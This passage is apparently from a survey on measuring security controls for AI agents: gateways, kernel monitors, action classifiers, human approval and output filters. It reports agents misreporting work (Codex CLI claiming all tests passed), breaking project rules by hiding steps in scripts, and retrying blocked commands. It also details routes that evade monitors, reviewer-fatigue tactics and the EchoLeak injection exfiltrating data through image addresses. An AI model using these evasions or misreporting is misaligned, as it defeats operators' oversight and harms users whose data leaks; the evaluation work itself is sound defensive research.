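| Routes that depend on the setup | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Routes bypassed | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Information available | Full content of each tool request | Tool name, arguments and session | File paths, network addresses and process history |
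| Records of unrelated programs | Few | Few | Many |

The gateway covers three routes instead of one if the operator also sends calls to local tool servers through it. The only route that bypasses the kernel is a tool whose effect stays within the harness's memory.

Five routes bypass every placement below the kernel:

- A tool running inside the harness opens a file or network connection directly.
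- The agent's code contacts a helper program on the same machine, which acts for it or passes the request on.
- The agent gives a job to the system's scheduler, which runs it later.
- A program that the agent started keeps running after the tool call has ended.
- A tool server sends a request back to the harness, for example asking the model to write some text.

A kernel control can check four of these. It can check the scheduled job only if it monitors the operations that the job eventually performs. The list omits the script in the office assistant example because a firewall can prevent direct connections, although no placement below the kernel can check them.

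The number five depends on how one divides the routes. Toyoda and colleagues give the file tools in Claude Code as an example of the first route, but according to Anthropic's documentation, permission rules, a control in the harness, govern those tools. The list of 15 may also be incomplete, since Toyoda and colleagues built it by studying real harnesses and consulting two AI models.

### Testing the predictions

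guardscope predicts a particular product's coverage from its source code. For each route, the analysis works out what the control would have to intercept and looks for code that does so. The verdict is checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain, and it comes with the files that support it. Toyoda and colleagues also classified dozens of systems by placement, mostly from documentation, and found that most products have the placements with narrower coverage.

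The second stage is a test run in which a program makes a real harness carry out 15 fixed actions. Seven are tool-server calls, and the other eight are file writes, process launches, uses of credentials and direct network connections. Together, the actions use only four of the routes. Before the test begins, the program tries an action that the policy must deny, and it continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. Without this check, actions would appear to have bypassed a control that hadn't finished starting up.

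A separate sensor, Tracee, records what the kernel did throughout the run, and guardscope checks the control's own log against these records. If an action took effect but the log has no decision for it, the action bypassed the control. A logged denial counts only if the kernel's records confirm that the action never happened. A control's log can't establish this by itself. For example, the main gateway in these tests came from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit's logs record what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not the outcome.

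The counts for three of the arrangements follow from the reported results:

| Arrangement | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for all tool servers, plus a firewall | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Harness permission checks, plus a gateway | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Kernel control (ActPlane) | 7 | 0 | 8 |

All three have 47% coverage, but they are not equivalent. The first leaves two fewer actions uncontrolled because the firewall blocks the direct connections. The second and third have no checked actions in common, since the harness and gateway checked the seven tool calls and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Combined, they would in principle cover 14 of the 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together.

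The ActPlane result also shows that predictions based on placement can overstate coverage. A control in the kernel could have checked all 15 actions in the test, across all four routes. ActPlane checked only seven of them because a kernel control intercepts only the operations for which its developers have written a hook. It had no hook that covered the tool calls, and a known gap let through one network message sent over UDP, a protocol that doesn't set up a connection first. It also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried. For the kernel, the runs confirm only that 13 routes is an upper limit, although Toyoda and colleagues describe them as confirming their predictions.

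The other results are more reassuring because the gateway had the same counts with a second, independently written harness, and several of the arrangements had the same counts on two types of processor. But the results for 11 of the 15 routes, including every route whose outcome depends on the setup, come from analysis alone. The kernel's records are also an imperfect reference because they contain no message content and don't identify which tool caused an operation, so guardscope has to use known targets, such as a particular file or address, to match records to actions.

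The test replays fixed actions that no language model chose. This makes it repeatable, but it misses the alternative routes a model may try after being blocked, which matter in practice. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. By default, the retry goes through the usual permission process, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry without asking the user.

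### How much a missed route matters

Most of these 15 actions were harmless, so the test doesn't show how often a coverage gap lets real violations through. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for its own system with 190 generated coding sessions. In 114 of them, the agent broke a project rule, such as one against committing code before running the tests. It sometimes did so with an ordinary tool call, and sometimes by putting the forbidden step in a script or behind a command that looked harmless.

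Three controls that inspect tool calls detected between 34% and 40% of the violations, while ActPlane detected 77.2%. The three did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of those hidden behind harmless-looking commands. Some of ActPlane's misses came from rules that the translating agent had made too narrow, not from gaps in coverage. After one round of corrections to the rules, ActPlane detected 94.7%. Its higher coverage also gave it more chances to raise false alarms, and rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 it raised.

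### Seeing more, understanding less

The kernel placement has the widest coverage and the least information about each action. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) compares the placements by the information each has for interpreting an action. A kernel control receives a request to connect to an address or write some bytes, not a request to "send an email". It can enforce a fixed ban on an address or a file, but by itself it can't determine whether an action fits what the user asked for. Code built into the agent's software has access to the user's request, the conversation and the reasoning, but it is the easiest to bypass because it misses any tool call that doesn't pass through it.

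*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives an example of how little information is available at the kernel level. Installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker both look like a connection to some address on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.

Adding a second control at a similar level doesn't usually increase coverage. When Toyoda and colleagues put a gateway in front of a harness with permission checks, the operator gained the full request and its headers for calls that the harness was already checking. All eight other actions still took effect without a check. They conclude that combining controls below the kernel adds information but no coverage. This is true of the five routes that bypass all of these controls, but it may be slightly too strong for the rest. They say that a gateway alone may check a call that one tool makes to another tool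 server, depending on the setup, but they mark the same call as bypassed when the harness also has permission checks, even though adding those checks shouldn't reduce what the gateway covers.

Combining information from different levels is more useful. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) matches an agent's messages to and from its model with the kernel operations that follow. This slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average. AgentSight only observes operations, whereas AgentBouncer, a control for coding agents, pauses each relevant operation before the kernel carries it out. If neither a fixed list nor an earlier decision determines whether to allow the operation, a language model receives it along with the user's task, the tool call and the agent's explanation. A network proxy supplies the address and content of each web request.

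Joos and Pradel compared AgentBouncer with Drift, a defence that checks tool calls against a plan. They hid attacks in a malicious tool, in a script already on the machine, and in the tests of a code repository. All of these attacks succeeded against Drift because the tool calls looked normal. Between 7% and 15% succeeded against AgentBouncer, mostly because it allowed an operation that did not look clearly harmful. AgentBouncer also raised the average time for a harmless task from 60 to 108 seconds.

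### Gaps in coverage claims

A coverage percentage is only as accurate as the list of routes used to calculate it. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) originally claimed that a kernel-based gateway checked 100% of 123 routes. A recount found 59 routes, of which 46 pass through the gateway, seven touch nothing that needs protection, and six reach protected resources unchecked. Coverage is therefore 78% of all routes, or 88% excluding the seven harmless ones. All six gaps are in direct requests to the kernel, where the gateway checks only eight of the 14 routes to protected resources, or 57%.

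Documentation that names what a control leaves out can be more useful than a percentage. Claude Code's command sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. According to Anthropic, the built-in file tools, local tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run outside it. A rule that stops shell commands from reading a file therefore doesn't stop the file-reading tool. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, virtual machine or similar boundary for users who want one limit on everything.

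A list that is correct in general can be wrong for a particular installation. Claude Code's command sandbox is off by default, and if it is turned on but can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. Microsoft describes a similar problem with its toolkit. If a developer forgets to load any policies, the dashboard can show an agent as "governed" while the toolkit allows every action, and all those actions would count as checked. guardscope's trial denial would catch this mistake, and an operator could easily run the same test.

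A control can also miss actions because of timing. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in all five tested frameworks that pause an agent until a person approves an action, a second action planned for the same step could run during the pause. If the office assistant asked for approval to make a payment and sent an email in the same step, the email would go out even if the employee then rejected the payment. In tests of this weakness with live models, the second action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the problem didn't appear, but an injection could reliably cause it.

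### Weighting by frequency or harm

guardscope gives each of its 15 actions equal weight, so coverage depends on the mix that its designers chose. If the test had contained 20 tool calls instead of seven, the harness checks would have scored 71% and ActPlane 25%, with no change to either control.

An operator could instead weight actions by how often the agent takes them or by how much harm they could do. Suppose the office assistant's operator can afford either the gateway or a monitor that checks every connection a script opens. These are invented figures:

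| Action | Times a day | Largest loss from one action | Control that checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail or database records | 94,800 | €0 | Gateway |
| Send an email | 5,000 | €5,000 | Gateway |
| Make a payment | 200 | €20,000 | Gateway |
| Open a connection from a script | 500 | €75,000 | Monitor |

The gateway covers 99.5% of actions by frequency, and the monitor covers 0.5%. If each type of action is instead weighted by its largest loss, the gateway covers 25% and the monitor 75%.

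Frequency is a reasonable weight for the agent's own mistakes, which are likely to be more common on the routes it uses most, but a poor one for attacks, because an attacker chooses the route and may need it only once. A route that the agent never normally uses, such as the scheduler, would have a weight of zero. Routine operations also dominate the count. AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per harmless task, and a fixed list of permissions settled 96.7% of them. The language model judged fewer than eight. A control could miss all of those and still have frequency-weighted coverage above 99.9%.

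Weighting by harm fits attacks better, but the weights are guesses. If the largest loss through a script were €20,000 instead of €75,000, the gateway would also have the higher harm-weighted coverage, at 56%. The operator would learn more from a list of the bypassed routes, with the largest plausible loss for each, than from either percentage.

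## Measuring tool-use controls

A control can check a harmful action and still allow it, or block a harmless one. To measure how often each error happens, evaluators need a record of every tool call the agent wrote, what the control decided about it, and what changed as a result.

### Three rates from one log

This invented log covers four short sessions of the office assistant. The operator's policy forbids paying unapproved accounts or sending customer data or company mail to outsiders. The operator also has a role contract, which lists the tools and argument values the assistant may use. It covers mail, the customer database and payments to approved accounts, but not the staff calendar or the mail settings.

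| Session | Action | Complies with policy | In role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read supplier mail | Yes | Yes | Ran |
| 1 | Pay an invoice to a new account | No | No | Blocked |
| 2 | Read supplier mail | Yes | Yes | Ran |
| 2 | Look up customers' phone numbers | Yes | Yes | Ran |
| 2 | Email the numbers to the supplier | No | Yes | Ran |
| 3 | Read a meeting request | Yes | Yes | Ran |
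| 3 | Open the staff calendar | Yes | No | Ran |
| 3 | Reply with a free time | Yes | Yes | Ran |
| 4 | Read supplier mail | Yes | Yes | Ran |
| 4 | Forward all future mail to an outside address | No | No | Ran |
| 4 | Send the employee a summary | Yes | Yes | Ran |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun define three rates for such a log. S is the set of scenarios (here, the sessions) and A is the set of executed actions, which leaves out the blocked payment:

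- Unsafe action rate (UAR): scenarios with at least one policy violation ÷ |S| = 2/4 = 50%.
- Policy adherence rate (PAR): actions that comply with the policy ÷ |A| = 8/10 = 80%.
- Out-of-role action rate (OORAR): actions the role contract doesn't allow ÷ |A| = 2/10 = 20%.

Only the forwarding rule is both out of role and a policy violation. Opening the calendar was out of role but harmless. The out-of-role rate misses the email with the phone numbers because it used a permitted tool and went to a permitted recipient. This rate is easy to compute, since a program can compare each call with a list, but deciding whether a message breaks a data policy usually takes judgment.

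An assistant can have both a high adherence rate and a high unsafe action rate when sessions are long. If each action independently complies with probability 0.99, a session of n actions contains at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.99^n. This probability is 10% for 10 actions, 63% for 100 and 87% for 200. To keep the unsafe action rate at 1% in 100-action sessions, the assistant would need an adherence rate of 99.99%.

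Violations probably cluster, since a hijacked agent may take several harmful actions in a row. With 99% adherence and 100 actions per session, the unsafe action rate could be anywhere from 1% of sessions, if a few sessions contain all the violations, to 100%, if every session has exactly one. An evaluator therefore has to measure both adherence and the unsafe action rate.

The unsafe action rate also includes harm that the attack success rate (ASR) leaves out. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful requests with and without "skills", reusable instructions for ordinary tasks such as uploading files. Of 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 contained a violation when the agent had skills. In 24 of those 50, the agent never completed the harmful goal, so the ASR would have counted the run as a failed attack.

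### Blocked calls

In session 1, the agent tried to pay a forged invoice, and the control blocked the payment. A weaker rule would have let it through. The three rates count only executed actions, so they show neither the agent's failure nor the control's success. If attempts counted as violations, the unsafe action rate would be 75%. The survey also defines adherence ambiguously. Its formula uses executed actions, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that a blocked call with a correct refusal increases the rate, which would make it 9/11, or 82%.

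Evaluations are clearer when they report how often the agent attempts something forbidden and, separately, what share of those attempts the control blocks. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) put a gate with fixed rules between coding agents and a mock web service. Agents attempted a forbidden request in five of the 90 steps behind the gate (5.6%), and the gate blocked all five. Every attempt came from the same agent, which matters to an operator choosing between agents. Zhang and colleagues exclude blocked calls from their unsafe action rate, and a guard that checked each call before execution cut that rate by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points. This measures the guard's effect but doesn't show whether the agents became less likely to attempt harmful actions.

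A control can also block a call without having judged it. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested reviewers on operations that were lawful under one set of permissions and forbidden under another, so a reviewer that always allows or always blocks gets half the cases wrong. One reviewer, a small Qwen model that had to write structured verdicts, let through none of the 80 forbidden operations, but it correctly denied only 22. The other 58 failed because the harness couldn't parse the model's answer, and the same fault helped stop 70 of the 80 lawful operations. When Jing and colleagues forced the output into a valid format, the reviewer still let through no forbidden operations, and 71 lawful ones succeeded.

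### Checking effects or asking a grader

Evaluators can establish what an action did by inspecting its effects, such as account balances, sent messages and changed files. They can also have a language model grade the run from its log. Dehghantanha and Homayoun prefer records of file changes and outgoing network traffic, and they warn against letting the system under test grade itself. Dhuri's results support the warning. In 11 of 36 steps with a particular rules file, OpenAI's Codex CLI passed the tests it had written itself and reported the task complete with all tests passing, but it failed more than half of the hidden tests.

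Effect checks have gaps too. Reading private messages changes no file or balance, so comparing the system before and after the run would miss it unless the evaluator also checks access logs. Each new kind of harm also needs a new check. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that model graders are more common, and this is probably why.

Graders make mistakes on the calls needed to distinguish the agent's behavior from the control's. In *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 often graded failed forbidden calls as harmless, although its instructions were to count attempts as dangerous. Gemini 3 Flash had access to the evidence files but made no tool calls in 64.5% of its judgments, so it often graded runs it hadn't inspected.

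Graders should at least be told to assess the agent and the control separately. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) uses a prompt that has the grader judge how far the unsafe action got, from exposure to the attack through to a realized effect, and then whether the defence was effective, partial or too late. A denied call counts as an unsafe attempt only if the operation was unauthorized or unsafe in itself. A forged payment would count, but a legitimate payment that failed because the bank was offline would not.

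### Privilege-escalation distance

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose a measure that needs no attacks. The evaluator draws a graph whose nodes are stages of the agent's pipeline and whose arrows show which stage can influence which. Privilege-escalation distance (PED) is the length of the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

PED = min dist(u, π), over all untrusted inputs u and privileged actions π

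Each arrow has length 1 unless the evaluator specifies otherwise, and a higher distance is supposed to mean more barriers.

Suppose the office assistant has two routes from a supplier's email to a privileged action. One leads to a payment through the model and the approved-accounts rule. The other leads to outgoing mail through the model and a filter that blocks the words "customer list". Both routes have length 3, although an attacker can evade the filter by writing "list of customers". Adding a logging service before the payment tool would increase the length of the payment route to 4 without stopping anything.

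An evaluator could instead give each arrow the length −ln(p), where p is the probability that an attack gets past that step. If the word filter lets through 90% of attacks and the accounts rule lets through 1%, their lengths are 0.11 and 4.6. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path is the route most likely to succeed. But this assumes that the steps fail independently, and the evaluator has to measure every p against a capable attacker. With those measurements, a list of routes and their pass rates is more informative than the length of the shortest path alone.

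The unweighted distance is still useful while an operator is designing a system, because a very short path can reveal a missing check. In session 4 of the log, no check separated the model from the mail settings, so the distance was 2.

### What a policy permits

A low attack success rate doesn't show that a control's rules are tight, because the agent may never have proposed the harmful calls that the rules would have allowed. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the standing rent order, but the notice contains an injected instruction to redirect a different standing order to the attacker. Both calls use the same tool with different arguments. If the agent ignores the injection, the attack counts as failed even if the control would have allowed the call.

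Two of the controls in their study restrict tool calls in different ways. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of allowed tools and arguments. The model proposes changes to the list as the agent reads tool results. A solver then checks whether the new list would allow anything the old one forbade. If so, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. CaMeL is an information-flow control. A planner model writes a program for the task, and CaMeL tracks where each value in the program came from, so it can refuse to send money to an account number that came from an untrusted email.

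Progent reduced the ASR on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the list. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Progent's check on each call is deterministic, but a model writes the rules, so they can differ between runs. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their test with identical input, 5% to 8% of Progent's verdicts changed.

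To measure excess permissions, Sharma and colleagues took AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and generated calls that each task does not need, such as reading the wrong file or paying an unknown account. They then presented these calls to each control directly. Over-privilege leakage is the harm-weighted share that the control allows:

leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of unneeded calls offered

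The weight is 1 for a reversible read and 27 for an irreversible action that affects funds or a third party. They also measured the share of required calls that the control allows, and the share of optional calls, which the task is entitled to make but can do without, that it refuses. An attack counts as admitted if the control would allow every call it needs. These results use Claude Sonnet 5 to write the rules or judge the calls:

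| Control | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Optional calls refused | Attacks admitted | Tasks completed without and with the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 8.8% | 25 of 609 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 41.5% | 16 of 609 | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 22.7% | 34 of 609 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 30.9% | 46 of 609 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
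| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | – | 1.3–2.5% | 74 of 581 | 92.4%, 89.0% |
| List of allowed tool names only | 35.5% | 100% | – | 99 of 609 | – |

Progent and AC4A have nearly the same leakage, but Progent didn't reduce task completion, while AC4A reduced it by 35 points. CaMeL admitted the fewest attacks but refused many calls that were authorized for the tasks. Its effect on completion depends on the model. With the smaller Haiku 4.5 as planner and agent, completion fell by only four points. The confidence intervals for leakage overlap among the first four controls, so the table doesn't establish which has the lowest leakage. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on how Sharma and colleagues constructed each call.

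Auto mode allowed about three times as much excess privilege as the other controls, partly because it is meant to block destructive or irreversible actions and those aimed outside the user's environment, not every action a task could do without. The test was also unusual because Sharma and colleagues had to tell the agent, in its system prompt, to make each call. Still, auto mode would have admitted 13% of these attacks if the agent had proposed them. In the Trajectory Labs test, no attack on Claude models in auto mode succeeded. The two tests used different attacks, but the gap suggests that an ASR of zero depends heavily on the agent's own resistance.

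### Error rates of an action classifier

The basic measures for a learned classifier are again its miss rate and its false-alarm rate. Auto mode's classifier has two stages, the first of which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs toward blocking. If the first stage flags a call, the second reasons about the call and can clear it. On real traffic, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous calls, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on real overeager actions and from 1.8% to 5.7% on synthetic examples of data theft.

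Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently in April 2026 and found far higher error rates. They used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Anthropic later had the safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into coding sessions, then improved the classifier. These are the published rates for the full classifier:

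| Test set | Harmful calls missed | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, before and after the improvements | 12%, 7% | – |
| A dangerous command in 1,053 testers' sessions | 11% | – |
| Ambiguous requests, the 160 actions it judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |
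| Ambiguous requests, all 253 state-changing actions | 81.0% | – |

The 81.0% includes a coverage gap, since 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The 70.3% reflects errors in the classifier's judgment, and Anthropic's analysis suggests that it misjudges consent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's history. Requests with an unclear scope expose this weakness. An operator whose staff write vague requests should therefore expect a miss rate above 17%, though the classifier has changed since April.

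As with auto mode, the results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard model depended on the test set. It correctly judged all 160 test cases that Jing and colleagues wrote, but wrongly denied 174 of 767 lawful requests in public examples from two access-control systems.

The rate of harmless calls blocked is also higher when measured per session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer where roughly 10% of sessions included a denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. If sessions are about that long, false alarms alone could explain the figure. Checking this would require reading a sample of the denials. Each false alarm causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason and can usually find another way or ask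 the user for approval. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval.

### Human approval

Asking a person to approve an action is also a control. Its basic measures are the share of actions sent for approval, the share of requests approved, and the share of planted harmful requests that reviewers reject.

The approval rate is difficult to interpret by itself. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and Anthropic suggests that many of them click through prompts by reflex. However, if 97% of the requests were fine, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Evaluators can resolve this ambiguity by planting requests that should be rejected. Anthropic's paid testers rejected about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have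 been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but the decline within sessions is good evidence of approval fatigue.

The content of the approval prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effects clear. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer needs to know where the file's contents came from.

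| What the prompt showed | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect summarized | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The volunteers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, though they also approved slightly fewer legitimate ones. The benefit of the summary over the full log is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. The volunteers caught many more violations than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because half of the volunteers' 12 requests were violations. Reviewers who see one harmful request in several hundred have less reason to look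 closely.

Showing people fewer permission prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group first wrote their own rules, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked only about 40%. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since most people in every group were happy for the agent to phone the airport about their flight, which was one of the actions counted as excessive.

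For a third group, a model selected which actions to send for approval. It sent all seven excessive actions, a detection rate of 100%, but people approved 46% of them. Testing only the model would therefore have overstated how well the control worked.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from simulations that sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe. The rates from Anthropic's testers show how this could happen. Suppose the office assistant attempts ten harmful actions in a day. One guard sends 500 actions to a reviewer, including all ten harmful ones, and the tired reviewer catches 5% of those ten, or 0.5 on average. A more selective guard sends 20 actions, including six of the harmful ones, and the fresher reviewer catches 17% of those six, or about one. Attackers could also deliberately tire the reviewer by triggering many harmless requests before the harmful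 one. Google DeepMind researchers anticipate this tactic, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

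## Measuring output controls

Output controls screen the text an assistant writes, which can leak data even when a reviewer has judged every tool call correctly. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for an internet standards body, counts nearly everything an agent produces as output: answers, code, tool parameters, memory entries and messages to other agents. Answers can contain links and images, and a browser or mail program may load an image without a click.

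A harmless-looking answer is weak evidence that no data leaked. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant when a parcel will arrive. The assistant calls the courier's tracking tool, as its permission rules allow, and pastes the customer's whole record into the "notes" field. It then answers, "The parcel arrives on Thursday." A filter on the answer finds nothing to remove, and it runs after the data has left. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for removing data from models, warns that tool calls can carry private information that the final answer omits.

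### Clean answers, leaking runs

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how often agents leak sensitive data in *AgentLeak*. Each of their 1,000 scenarios gives the agents a store of sensitive fields, typically 29, of which the task needs about three. Any other field that appears in an output channel counts as a leak. They ran the scenarios on five models, with one agent coordinating another, and got 4,979 usable runs.

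| Channel | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of runs, the answer was clean but a message or memory entry leaked. These made up about 60% of the runs that leaked, which is the share that a check on answers would miss. El Yagoubi and colleagues give that share as 41.7%, which is the figure for all runs. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, while almost none of their answers leaked.

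The 68.8% figure reflects how much data is in messages between agents in the same company, where a later attack or a careless log could expose it. Those messages are not thefts, so the figure for outside tools is closer to what most operators mean by a leak. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. More internal exposure doesn't always lead to more theft. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) reports that giving an agent more sensitive content to work with did not consistently make complete extraction more likely.

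A control's measured effectiveness also depends on which channel is measured. In another test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, a filter on final answers cut the leak rate in those answers from 48% to 1%, but the rate in internal channels stayed at 31%.

### Five measures

An operator can describe most output failures with these measures, provided each comes with a list of the channels it covers:

- Leak rate: sessions in which protected data reaches someone not entitled to it, over all sessions.
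- Record exposure: distinct protected records that leak, over all protected records the agent can reach.
- Detection rate of a data filter: leaking outputs that the filter blocks or cleans, over all outputs that would otherwise leak.
- Wrongful redaction rate: permitted items that the filter removes, over all permitted items it screens.
- Persistence: later sessions in which a planted memory still changes the agent's behavior, over all later sessions.

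### One large leak or a hundred small ones

Suppose two versions of the office assistant each run 10,000 sessions with access to 50,000 customer records. Version A leaks once, exposing 10,000 records, while version B leaks 100 times, exposing one new record each time. The last row uses severity weights from El Yagoubi and colleagues, who give a social security number or a diagnosis a weight of 1 and a phone number a weight of 0.5.

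| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | 0.01% | 1% |
| Record exposure | 20% | 0.2% |
| Data in each record | Phone number | Social security number |
| Severity-weighted total | 5,000 | 100 |

Version B is 100 times worse by leak rate, but version A is 100 times worse by number of records leaked and 50 times worse by weighted total. The weights are debatable, since they make leaking two phone numbers as bad as leaking one social security number. Version B would have the higher total only if a social security number counted more than 100 times as much as a phone number. El Yagoubi and colleagues did not calculate weighted scores for their main results because they recorded only whether each channel leaked. Han and colleagues' draft uses only pass rates, so a leak of one record and a leak of 10,000 each count as one failed test.

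Severity-weighted totals are also unstable when large leaks are rare. A test with 1,000 sessions would have about a 90% chance of missing version A's leak, which would give version A a perfect score. Evaluators should also report the largest number of records that one session could send out, which they can work out from the agent's permissions without waiting for a leak.

### Marker strings

To count leaks, an evaluator needs a way to recognize leaked data. The simplest is to plant marker strings, also called canaries, among the real records, such as a random 12-letter surname in a fake customer record. The evaluator then searches every output channel for the markers. A match is almost certainly a leak, because the string is very unlikely to appear otherwise.

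Markers miss data that the agent has reworded. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared detection methods on 1,000 labelled pieces of text:

| Method | Leaks detected | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Marker strings | 8.0% | 0% |
| Markers and patterns for known formats | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Language-model judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

Of the 226 leaks sorted by type, 184 were paraphrases. For example, an agent might write that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of giving the diagnosis code. The 8% figure partly reflects the test design, since only some of the sensitive values were markers. The last row is odd because adding detectors to a judge should not reduce its false alarms.

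An attacker can also have the agent encode the data, so a search for the original marker finds nothing. Some leaks contain no data to search for. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, points out that an agent can let someone infer a fact it never states. If the office assistant will discuss every customer except those who owe money, its refusal to discuss a customer reveals that the customer is in debt.

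A leak rate based on markers is a minimum because markers can miss leaks. A judge can both miss leaks and report false ones, though an expert who reviewed 100 of the leaks found by El Yagoubi and colleagues' full method confirmed 94 of them.

### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and files. An attacker sent an employee an email containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email and put confidential data in the address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

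Copilot's filter for removing outside links did not recognize every way of writing one. Copilot was also supposed to load images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft service on an approved domain could pass the request on. Aim Security found the flaw. Microsoft fixed it before the public disclosure in June 2025 and reported no known attacks on customers.

The measures an operator might have used would have given very different results:

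| Measure | Would it have registered EchoLeak? |
|---|---|
| Confidential data in the visible answer | No |
| Harmful tool calls | No, because the program displaying the answer made the request |
| Requests to unapproved domains | No, because the domain was approved |
| Detection rate of the link filter | Only if the test included this way of writing a link |
| Marker strings in every address the program loads | Yes, unless the data was encoded |
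| Data arriving at a test server outside the company | Yes |

The last measure is the most reliable because it doesn't depend on the route, but it works only in a test where the evaluator plays the attacker. In live use, the operator has to record requests where they start. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent. The request came from the provider's servers, so logs from the user's browser and computer could not show it.

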